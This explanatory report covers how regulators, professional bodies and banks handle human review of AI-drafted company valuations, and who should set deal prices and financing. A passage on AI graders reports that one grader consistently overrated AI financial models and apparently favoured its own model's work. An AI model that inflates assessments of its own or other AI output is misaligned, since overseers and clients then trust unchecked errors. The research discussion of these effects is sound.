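Large American banks also have federal bank regulators. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaces guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover independent advisers outside banking groups.

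The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", as well as rule-based processes and software that do not use such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

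The footnote excludes the AI system that drafts a DCF but doesn't mention the spreadsheet the system produces, so the spreadsheet has to be tested against the definition separately. A DCF turns data into an estimate and relies on financial theory for discounting and the cost of equity. It is unclear whether it counts as complex or as simple arithmetic.

The exclusion can be read two ways. If the condition that no theory lies behind the work applies to spreadsheet arithmetic as well as to processes and software, a DCF is not excluded, because it has a theory behind it. If the condition applies only to processes and software, a bank can argue that the invented company's DCF is simple arithmetic, since the hardest operation in its 15 calculated cells is dividing by a power of 1.09.

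A bank could reasonably exclude that short DCF from the definition and include a full LBO model, which has hundreds of formulas, several financing scenarios and a loop between interest and debt repayment. Multiplying $160 million of EBITDA by 10 is clearly simple arithmetic. The 2011 guidance did not contain the word "complex" or the exclusion for spreadsheets, so it was easier to argue that a DCF was a model.

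Even if a DCF qualifies, the bank may have to do little under the guidance, which recommends matching controls to a model's importance. That importance depends on the model's purpose and on how much its output affects the bank's business decisions. An advisory DCF mainly affects the client's decision, so a bank might class it as immaterial and do little beyond recording that it exists. A lender model that supports the bank's own $900 million loan for a buyout is different because an error could cost the bank money directly.

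For important models, the Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking practices. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls themselves for tools outside the guidance, including generative AI. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents on their own.

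The agencies intended to ask the industry about those concerns. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the same guidance, the OCC promised a joint request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. In June the request was still a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of November. The FDIC did issue a request on its own, but it concerns examinations of banks' technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

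### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC was the first to act on its own, publishing the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. The bulletin introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework is mainly about generative AI and AI agents, which the April guidance left out. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). That list does not include separate broker-dealers in the same group as a bank, where merger advisers usually work.

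The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

An AI-drafted DCF is low-risk internal drafting while it stays with the deal team, but the same file may later go to a client's board. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that examiners may consider, and a board can't easily undo a sale after it closes. According to Jones Day, the framework's lowest tier also requires that the use expose no customer or financial data. A deal model usually contains a client's unpublished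 forecasts, so it probably belongs in a higher tier even when a person controls every step.

A higher tier doesn't automatically require review, because the framework sets no fixed controls for any tier. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the text mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* sensibly advises banks to consider human approval for consequential decisions, but they aren't obliged to follow this advice.

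Examiners can still put pressure on a bank by asking questions. Reuters reported in October that US regulators were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions and whether the banks could audit what their AI agents had done (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Sources in the two Reuters stories named lending, customer checks, sanctions screening and cybersecurity, but not merger valuations, so a bank's advisory business may have felt little of this pressure.

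The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote doesn't give the reviewer's name or qualifications. Such a statement may be enough for a guide to examiners, but a client who received one about a $1,672 million valuation wouldn't know who to contact with questions.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines "model" much as US regulators did in 2011. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into an output. This definition has no general exclusion for spreadsheets, so a DCF fits more easily than it does under SR 26-2. SS1/23 calls for independent validation of models in proportion to their importance,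 but it sets expectations rather than binding rules and is aimed at banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. It discusses AI as a source of model risk but has no specific requirement for AI-drafted company valuations.

The Senior Managers Regime, which is binding law, makes named executives at British financial firms responsible for particular parts of the business. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in an executive's area, regulators can take action against that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This applies whether or not the business uses AI. The head of investment banking therefore has a strong reason to have someone review the AI agents' drafts, but the regime doesn't require anyone to review a particular DCF.

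The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The finance uses on its high-risk list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Valuing a company is not on the list, so the duty doesn't cover an AI-drafted DCF for a merger. The classification depends on how an organisation uses a system. Recruitment is on the list, so a bank that used the same technology to screen job applicants could come under the duty.

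### Professional standards and contracts

RICS, the professional body for surveyors, has gone further than the financial regulators. Its standard on the responsible use of AI in surveying took effect in March 2026. Where AI has a material effect on their work, members must use professional judgement to assess how reliable its output is and record their conclusion in writing. The standard binds only RICS members and the firms RICS regulates, so it does not apply to most investment bankers.

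Review duties can therefore differ within a single deal. Suppose a hotel group is for sale, and a RICS member uses AI to help value its buildings while a bank's AI agent builds the DCF. The RICS member must assess and document the reliability of the AI's output. The banker has no equivalent duty for the DCF, even though the building values may be among its inputs. IVS 105 would require a valuer's judgement for the DCF only if the bank had agreed to follow the International Valuation Standards.

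AI developers also impose conditions on their customers. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including financial activities and credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain high-risk output, including investment advice, before it goes to consumers. That requirement applies only to consumer-facing uses, so it wouldn't cover a bank that advises a company's board. OpenAI's wording could cover an agent that set a deal price by itself, but a draft DCF is less clearly a "decision".

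These policies are a weak safeguard for a bank's client. The developer can suspend a customer that breaks them, but it rarely sees what a bank does with a spreadsheet after the agent finishes. The client isn't a party to the agreement and usually can't enforce it. Developers can also change their policies, and a large bank may have negotiated different terms.

The client's contract with the bank is more useful. A board could ask for a clause in the engagement letter stating that a named banker will check the formulas, compare the main inputs with their sources and be available to explain each important assumption. If the bank then sent an unchecked AI draft, the client could complain of a broken promise without proving that any regulator required a review. A bank might resist the clause because it would give clients another reason to sue, but the board would at least learn something from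 the bank's objections about how it reviews its work.

### What "qualified" means

None of these texts has a full definition of a person qualified to review an AI-drafted valuation. They each describe part of one.

| Text | Force | Names AI? | What qualifies the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on members | No | Registration as a principal, and experience or training for the task |
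| FINRA Rule 5150 | Binding on members | No | Qualifications that the firm sets for its committee; some approvers from outside the deal team |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Only to exclude generative and agentic AI | Expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made |
| OCC framework | Aid for examiners | Yes | Enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, in Steptoe's summary |
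| EU AI Act | Binding, but only for high-risk uses | Yes | Competence, training and authority |
| International Valuation Standards | Binding where someone adopts them | Not in the current chapter on models | Qualifications, ability and experience as a valuer |

Every row includes knowledge in some form. The reviewer of an AI-drafted DCF has to know both what a discount rate is for and how to follow a formula. Years of experience are only a rough guide to this knowledge, because a banker can advise clients for 20 years and rarely look at a formula.

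A reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to stop the file from going out. A first-year analyst may understand the DCF better than anyone else on the team, but if the managing director can send it to the client over the analyst's objection, the analyst has only given advice. The reviewer also needs some distance from the work. The vice president who chose the 9% discount rate can explain it but is badly placed to judge whether the explanation is convincing.

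When a firm wants one principal to supervise several offices, FINRA adds the condition that the person have the capacity and time to do so. This condition doesn't formally apply to a banker who receives six AI-built models on the same afternoon, but it is just as relevant, because someone with the right registration and no time to open the files can't review them.

One person doesn't always have all these qualities. A managing director who hasn't used Excel in 25 years may have the registration, the authority and a good sense of what buyers will pay, but be unable to find a formula that points to the wrong column. An associate from another deal team could find it but might not be a registered principal. A bank could reasonably have the associate check the workbook and the managing director judge the result, with a principal outside the deal supervising both. It should record who checked what.

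As they apply to bankers, none of these texts specifically requires training in how AI drafts fail, although AI makes different errors from analysts. Rule 3110 arguably covers this, because it requires supervisors to have experience or training for their assigned responsibilities. A firm that asks supervisors to review AI drafts should be able to explain what has prepared them to do so.

### Where no rule requires a review

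The gaps are clearest when a deal has no fairness opinion. Owners selling a private company often don't ask for one, so Rule 5150 doesn't apply to the discounted cash flow (DCF) model they relied on in accepting the price. Rule 3110 still requires the bank to supervise the deal, but it doesn't necessarily require anyone to check the model closely.

A bank may also show a company a valuation to win its business, when there may be no transaction yet for a principal to review. The firm's procedures for correspondence may cover the email that carries the valuation, but they are designed to identify complaints, instructions and messages that raise regulatory concerns. They are unlikely to catch a wrong growth rate in an attachment.

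FINRA's rules don't bind a company that uses an AI agent to do its own valuation of an acquisition. The company's directors have duties to shareholders, and section 141(e) gives them a reason to rely on a competent person, but no rule discussed here requires the finance department to have a qualified person review the model. The same is true of an investment fund that builds its own LBO model, although the fund may have duties to its investors under other laws.

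It is debatable whether regulators should close these gaps with a rule specific to AI. A client who overpays because of a wrong formula loses the same amount whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, which favours rules that apply regardless of the technology. A rule that applied only to AI output would also be easy to avoid. For instance, an analyst could retype the agent's figures. Regulators would also have to keep the rule's definitions current, and even the official name for the technology changed between April and November 2026.

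However, rules that ignore the technology assume that a supervisor can question whoever built the model. If an AI agent builds it, the firm is still responsible for the result, but the deal team may not include anyone who knows how the file works. Extending Rule 5150's check on valuation analyses to every valuation that a client relies on would address both concerns, since it would apply to human and AI drafts alike. It would also add work to many small deals, so regulators would need to set a threshold.

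A bank's own procedures could make review by a qualified person binding. FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to enforce their written supervisory procedures as well as to have them. If a bank's procedures say that a qualified person must check every AI-drafted valuation before it leaves the bank, and the bank sends drafts out unchecked, FINRA could treat the failure as a breach of Rule 3110, even though no regulator had asked for the check.

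## What makes a review effective

An effective review can change the work, so the reviewer needs competence, time, access to the sources and formulas, and the power to reject the valuation. Requiring a qualified person to check every AI-drafted valuation can still produce only signatures. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a way for accountants to work with AI, warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

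### How to tell a review from a sign-off

Competence covers both the finance and the formulas, and two bankers can supply it between them.

Inspecting a spreadsheet is slow, so it is easy to check whether a reviewer spent enough time on it. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls, describes an experiment in which students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas. At that pace, a workbook with 200 unique formulas would take about seven and a half hours, so a banker who approved one 30 minutes after receiving it did not fully inspect it.

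Reviewers need access to the live workbook and the source documents, because in a PDF a typed $25.44 looks the same as a calculated one. Access should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer who can open the cited page with one click is more likely to look at it than one who has to request the file from another team.

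Reviewers must have the power to reject a draft even if that means postponing the client meeting. A bank can check how often its reviewers have used this power. If a reviewer has approved 200 AI drafts and returned none, either the drafts were exceptionally good or one of the other three conditions was missing.

### A procedure in eight steps

The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. A tie-out is wasted if the reviewer has the wrong version of the file, and nobody can tell how much an assumption matters until the formulas work.

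1. Scope. The reviewer notes which version they are checking, its valuation date and the decision it supports, then confirms that the file does what the deal team asked for. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, one agent had to build a daily model and produced a monthly approximation. ICAEW's checklist also covers missing sections and hidden sheets, rows and columns.

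2. Tie-out. The reviewer opens the source of each input that affects the result, compares the figures and looks for a more recent document.

3. Formula inspection. Starting from the share price and working backwards, the reviewer reads every unique formula and checks that it stays the same across the forecast years. According to ICAEW, AI is "notorious" for changing formulas partway across a forecast. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, an AI error that repeats consistently. Comparing neighbouring cells reveals a changed formula, but only reading the formula reveals one that is wrong everywhere.

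4. Stress tests of inputs. The reviewer changes one input at a time and predicts the result before looking. If first-year cash flow doubles, the invented company's enterprise value should double from $1,672 million to $3,344 million. If it rises only to about $2,098 million, someone has typed in the terminal value.

5. Independent recalculation. The reviewer rebuilds the core of the valuation in a blank sheet from the labelled inputs, without copying any formulas. For the invented company this means 15 calculated cells. A rebuilt value of $25.44 against the draft's $27.68 would expose the four-year discounting error.

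6. Challenge of assumptions. The reviewer asks whoever chose each important assumption for the reason, and tries a plausible alternative. They should also look for disagreements that the draft passes over. In *DeepFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment analysis, the agents made little effort to reconcile a finance chief's view with an analyst's when the two conflicted.

7. Consistency across files. The reviewer compares the workbook with the slides, the memo and any opinion letter. Lau and colleagues name mismatches between files among the main obstacles for AI agents. People cause them too, for instance by correcting $27.68 in the workbook and leaving it on slide 14.

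8. Record of changes. The reviewer writes down what changed, who changed it, why, and how far the value moved. They then repeat the stress tests, because a correction can break something else.

Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors for decades, would put most of the effort into the third step. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), he argues that people tend to choose test inputs likely to confirm that a spreadsheet works, and that they rarely know what the correct output should be. Not knowing the correct output is less of a problem for a DCF, because a reviewer can work out some answers in advance, as with the doubled cash flow. But a few successful tests don't prove that the rest of the workbook is right.

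Senior bankers often give a model a quick look for reasonableness. Panko thinks this is a good way to begin, but knows of no evidence that it greatly reduces errors or catches the most serious ones. If a managing director says that $25.44 feels too high, the reviewer has a reason to look further but still has to do the inspection.

### Two errors from before generative AI

Lazard advised SolarCity, a solar panel company, on its sale to Tesla in 2016. Lazard's analysis counted some of SolarCity's projected debt twice, which undervalued the company's shares.

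Formula inspection would have caught this double counting if the reviewer had listed every loan beside the cell that subtracted it, since each loan should appear once. A stress test can confirm what the inspection finds. In the earlier example, the model adds the invented company's $60 million short-term loan to borrowings that already include it. If that loan grows by $50 million, total borrowings rise by the same amount, and each share should lose $1 in value. In the faulty model, each share loses $2 because the model subtracts the increase twice. The test works only if the reviewer changes the loan everywhere it appears.

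In the 2014 sale of TIBCO, the share count included some restricted shares twice, once in the total of outstanding shares and again on a separate line. (Restricted shares are ones that staff receive but can't sell until they meet certain conditions.)

Suppose a company's 50 million outstanding shares already include 2 million restricted shares, and someone adds those again to get 52 million. A buyer willing to pay $1,248 million for all the shares would offer $24 each, although the correct count would allow $24.96. An ordinary tie-out, which checks each figure against its source, could miss this error because each figure could match even though the sum is wrong. A tie-out of the total would catch it, because the reviewer would read what "outstanding" includes and compare the final count with the company's share records.

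### How many errors people find

In a 1999 experiment, Panko had students look for errors in a spreadsheet alone and then in teams of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, and teams found 83%. He also cites a 1993 study by Dennis Galletta and others, in which people found 56% of the errors. Experienced spreadsheet users in that study did no better than inexperienced ones.

*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) found that experience did help. Bishop and McDaid gave 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 students a workbook with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 79% of the formula errors and the students 63%. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier study may have missed the difference because its participants rated their own expertise.

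Experience didn't help with every error. One formula used a limit of 7,000 where the sheet's instructions called for 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students, possibly because the professionals understood the formula at a glance and didn't look closely. Another formula pulled the wrong figure from a different sheet. Again, 38% of the professionals fixed it, but another 46% noticed the error and replaced the formula with one that was also wrong. A bank therefore needs to check its reviewers' corrections as well as the original draft.

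People who inspected more of the cells corrected more errors, and the share they inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many they corrected. Speed also matters in software review, where reviewers read code line by line. In one study that Panko cites, the rate at which inspectors found errors fell by 62% when they went from 50 lines an hour to 200.

These results probably overstate what a banker would catch. The spreadsheets were small, and the participants knew they were looking for errors. On a live deal, the team hopes the file has no errors, and the reviewer doesn't know whether it has any.

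### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a workbook has 1,000 formulas and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Without a review, it contains five errors on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing none. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, two remain on average. The chance that any given formula is still wrong is 0.2%, so the chance of a completely clean file is:

(1 − 0.002)^1,000 = 13.5%

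A second reviewer who also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first, reduces the average number of remaining errors to 0.8 and raises the chance of an error-free file to about 45%.

Two bankers on the same desk are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose one of the five expected errors is of a kind that neither would recognise, such as a tax rule they both learned wrongly, and each reviewer catches three-quarters of the other four. The first reviewer still leaves two errors on average. The second leaves 1.25, so the chance of an error-free file is about 29%. Adding more reviewers with the same training cannot raise it above 37%, because they would all miss the same kind of error.

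Panko's experiment shows the same effect. If three students had each caught 63% of the errors, with their misses falling at random, they would have caught 95% by pooling their results. The real teams caught 83%. A second reviewer is still worthwhile, because the additional errors the teams caught were the ones individuals had the most trouble finding.

A bank can reduce shared blind spots by giving its reviewers different jobs. One might inspect the formulas while another rebuilds the valuation without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's notes. Choosing reviewers from different teams also helps. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers to criticise the same files, the bankers pointed out very different flaws, so even people in the same profession don't all miss the same things.

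Few banks are likely to know whether their reviewers catch 60% of errors or 30%. They could estimate the rate by planting known errors in practice files. The result would be an upper estimate, because tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors people detect (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026).

### When the draft comes from an AI system

An AI draft adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI content review is crucial*, an article in AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, attributes this to reviewers who trust AI blindly. Experiments suggest that professionals are more selective than that, but wrong AI answers still do harm. The most detailed experiments come from medicine.

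For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

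Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

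When the physicians were right at first and then saw a wrong AI answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but the difference matters for a bank that labels every input with a source and page. A reviewer who opens page 14 and finds the 9% rate there may stop asking whether it is right for this company.

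Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

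Time pressure may make reviewers' errors larger instead of more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in about 7% of 560 AI-assisted assessments, with or without a time limit. Under time pressure, however, their estimates appeared to be further from the correct value.

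### How far these results apply to bankers

A physician sees one suggestion at a time, for a case that usually has a right answer, while a banker receives a whole workbook in which some of the most important choices can't be proved right or wrong. A bad AI draft may therefore lower a banker's performance by more or less than 14 points.

Some research overstates automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine tested people on tasks outside their own work, and many of the participants were online workers with little reason to be careful. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

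Results were less reassuring in a study closer to banking, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), in which marketing and sales professionals reviewed AI analyses of marketing data. Although the researchers repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for some, they frequently missed critical flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. Associates know more about spreadsheets than most marketing staff, so this result applies best to senior bankers who no longer build models.

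Financial professionals can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt insecure about their AI skills gave less weight to good advice because a specialist had used AI to prepare it. The Illinois CPA Society (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports that the advice was that a client's proposed discount rate was aggressive, so an auditor who dismissed it would have been more likely to accept a bad rate. The Wisconsin School of Business describes a study that found the opposite among company managers whose firms used AI. They moved further towards an auditor's value for a patent when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person.

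The direction of the medical results probably carries over to bankers, because people in many fields have accepted wrong advice from machines. The size of the effect is unknown, and researchers are only beginning to measure it in related professions. For example, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* (Holmstrom and Peters) proposes two experiments on auditors but has no results yet. A bank that wants a figure for its own reviewers will have to test them.

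### Whether AI can do the checking

The best evidence in favour comes from Lau and colleagues' AI grader, which agreed with bankers 88.2% of the time on whether a piece of work met a given criterion, compared with 84.6% agreement among the bankers themselves.

However, the grader had the bankers' marking scheme, which sometimes gave the expected answer, such as earnings of about $2.70 a share in the first year. Checking a cell against a known answer is much easier than noticing that something is wrong, and a live deal has no marking scheme. Even with the scheme, 88.2% agreement means the grader and a banker would differ on about 18 of a typical task's 150 criteria.

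Krumdick and colleagues tested an AI grader with and without a marking scheme. Without the scheme, the correlation between its scores and the experts' scores was 0.20. With the scheme, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the grader still consistently overrated AI work. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 97.4% on five DCF tasks, while experts graded two of those tasks and gave 78.7% and 70.5%. A bank that relied on the AI grader's scores would have thought these financial models were nearly finished.

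Krumdick and colleagues found signs that their grader, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured that model's own work. If the same AI model drafts a valuation and then checks it, it may miss many of its own errors. A checker from a different developer should help, though it may have learned some of the same mistakes.

An AI checker is also likely to be weakest on assumptions. In *DeepFinance*, agents struggled to challenge assumptions they were given unless the request explicitly told them to. A bank can add that instruction, but a person still has to judge whether the objections are sound.

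AI may be more useful for showing a human reviewer where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on the average judgement of three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped.

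For a valuation, three AI models could rate each block of formulas, and the reviewer could start with the blocks marked red. The risk is that the reviewer then skips the green ones. Panko describes a similar problem with grammar checkers, where students who used one made more mistakes than those who didn't because they accepted its bad suggestions. An AI rating should change the order of the inspection, but the reviewer should still read the formulas that lead to the share price.

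### What a review costs

In Krumdick and colleagues' test, drafting a financial model with GPT-5.4 and grading it once took about three and a half hours, compared with 18.3 hours for a person to build it. That saves nearly 15 hours, not counting time spent fixing the draft.

The grading was lighter than a full review because the graders had a detailed marking scheme and didn't have to correct the errors they found. At the students' pace, inspecting 200 unique formulas takes seven and a half hours, so two reviewers need 15 hours in total. Producing the AI draft brings the total to about 16 hours, close to the time a person needs to build the model. But a person's model also needs review, and with the same two reviewers, building and reviewing it would take more than 33 hours. The AI draft therefore still saves about 17 hours.

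A bank should base review time on the size of the workbook and what depends on it, even though it may be tempted to cut the review when AI shortens drafting. Panko recommends that testing take 25% to 40% of development time, which is roughly five to seven hours for an 18.3-hour build. For a one-hour AI draft, the same rule would allow 15 to 24 minutes, although the workbook has just as many formulas.

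Reviewers' trust in the drafter also affects the total time spent, including the work caused by missed errors. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with reviewers that were apparently AI models, so the results may not apply to people. When the reviewers were told that the drafter's error rate was 3%, although it was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes per draft, which would be worthwhile only if a missed error added less than about 95 minutes of work. In the experiment, each missed error counted as 600 minutes.

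In a merger, a missed error can cost far more than a review. At $500 an hour, 15 hours of review cost $7,500. Most errors wouldn't lead to losses, because a committee or the other side's bankers might notice them. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of overpaying by $112 million, the size of the four-year discounting error, has an expected cost of $112,000. The client would bear most of that loss while the bank pays for the review, so the bank has less reason to be thorough than the client would like.

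A reviewer with limited time has to choose what to leave out. Panko objects to checking only the formulas that look risky, because ordinary formulas are so much more numerous that they probably contain more errors in total. For a valuation, the better test is whether a formula affects the price, however simple it looks. By that test, the cell that subtracts net debt takes priority over a chart of past revenue.

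How reviewers should divide their time will also change as the tools improve. In *MBABench-2.0*, stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building financial models, but they misread the task and made errors of professional judgement just as often as weaker ones. If that pattern holds in banks, reviewers will be able to spend less time checking formulas, and should use the time saved to compare the draft with the request and question its assumptions.

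## Who should decide price and financing structure

A reviewer can confirm that $25.44 a share is a sound estimate for the invented company, but if a buyer offers $24, somebody still has to accept or refuse. Responding to the offer involves calculating a value, recommending an answer and making the decision, and the case for using AI is different for each.

Calculating means working out what follows from a set of inputs, for example that a 9% discount rate gives a value of $25.44. Recommending means picking an option for the board, such as refusing $24 and asking for $26, and giving reasons. Deciding means committing someone to an option. Once the board signs an agreement to sell at $24, the company generally has to honour it, even if a better model later gives a value of $28.

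AI systems already do calculations, and they have begun to make recommendations. They suggest deals to bankers and help some clients compare pitches from rival banks, according to the Hindustan Times story. News Anyway's *OpenAI Investment Banking Hire Signals a Push Into Enterprise Finance* (2026) reports that OpenAI has advertised for a former banker who can tell where AI should "automate execution, support decision-making, or remain subject to human review". But human review checks work that already exists, so a person could review every page of a recommendation without ever choosing the price.

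### Who decides today

In a merger, the target's board decides whether to sell. Delaware law requires the board to approve the merger agreement, and every director must be a natural person. Shareholders usually vote too, but only on the deal the board puts to them. In a leveraged buyout, the fund decides how much to bid and each lender decides how much to lend.

A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is less clear-cut. According to Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026), the company publishes a price range, its managers present the business to investors, and the final price is set the day before trading begins. The board often delegates the last negotiation to a pricing committee of a few directors.

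FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions* requires the lead bank to report orders regularly to the company's pricing committee, or to its board if it has no such committee. These reports must name each interested institution and the number of shares it wants, and give total demand from retail investors. After the sale settles, the bank must also report which institutions got shares and how many. The rule gives the company the information it needs to negotiate the price, but doesn't specify who sets it. The text dates from January 2020, and FINRA has since proposed changes, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

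The banks have to agree to the price too, because they usually buy the shares from the company and resell them. If a bank buys 10 million shares at $24 and investors will pay only $22, it loses $20 million before fees. A commitment committee of senior bankers usually approves such risks, so the bankers who want the deal don't make the final decision.

The price and number of shares in an offering can change until the end, as they did in Anthropic's IPO in November 2026. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but it sold about 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Selling the planned number of shares at the middle of the original range would have raised about $61 billion instead of $81 billion. A valuation helps set the price, but the number of shares depends on how much money the company wants and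 how much ownership its existing holders will give up.

A powerful client can decide most of this alone. When SpaceX went public in June, its team told banks how to market the shares and to whom, and banks agreed to underwrite the sale before they knew their fee, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026).

### A financing choice in numbers

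Suppose an owner is buying a company for $1,500 million. The company earns EBITDA of $150 million a year and pays 9% interest on its debt. For simplicity, tax and investment take $40 million every year, good or bad. The owner can borrow five or six times EBITDA.

| | Five times EBITDA | Six times EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $750m | $900m |
| Owner's own money | $750m | $600m |
| Interest per year | $67.5m | $81m |
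| Cash left in a normal year | $42.5m | $29m |
| Cash left if EBITDA falls 25% | $5m | −$8.5m |
| Largest fall in EBITDA the company can absorb | 28% | 19% |
| Owner's gain if the company's value rises to $2,000m | 67% | 83% |

The last row leaves out the cash the company earns in the meantime. Higher interest would narrow the gap between 67% and 83% but wouldn't close it over five normal years.

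An AI system can fill in this table in seconds. It can also calculate that the company could carry about $806 million of debt, or 5.4 times EBITDA, and still just cover its costs after a 25% fall. But somebody chose to prepare for a 25% fall, and the choice between the columns depends on who would bear the loss.

Suppose the company ends up worth $700 million, $800 million less than the owner paid. With the smaller debt, the owner loses $750 million and the lenders lose $50 million. With the larger debt, the owner loses $600 million and the lenders lose $200 million. Borrowing more moves $150 million of the loss from the owner to the lenders, who will probably want compensation. If they charge 10% on the larger debt, interest rises to $90 million and the shortfall after a 25% fall grows from $8.5 million to $17.5 million.

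A fund that owns 20 companies could easily put in the missing $8.5 million, while a family with all its money in this company might lose control of it to the lenders. Even if both accepted every number in the table, the fund could sensibly borrow six times EBITDA and the family five.

The bank may also be at risk. If it has promised the $900 million and investors will then pay only 95 cents on the dollar for the loans, it loses $45 million before fees. Capital.ro's *Wall Street câștigă 550 de milioane de dolari din listarea Anthropic* (2026) reports that HSBC, for example, had to accept a large cut in the value of a $300 million financing for a troubled data centre project in New Mexico. It also reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect the default rate on loans to highly indebted companies to more than double in 2027. A commitment committee that takes this forecast seriously might refuse a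 loan that the owner and the AI system both favour.

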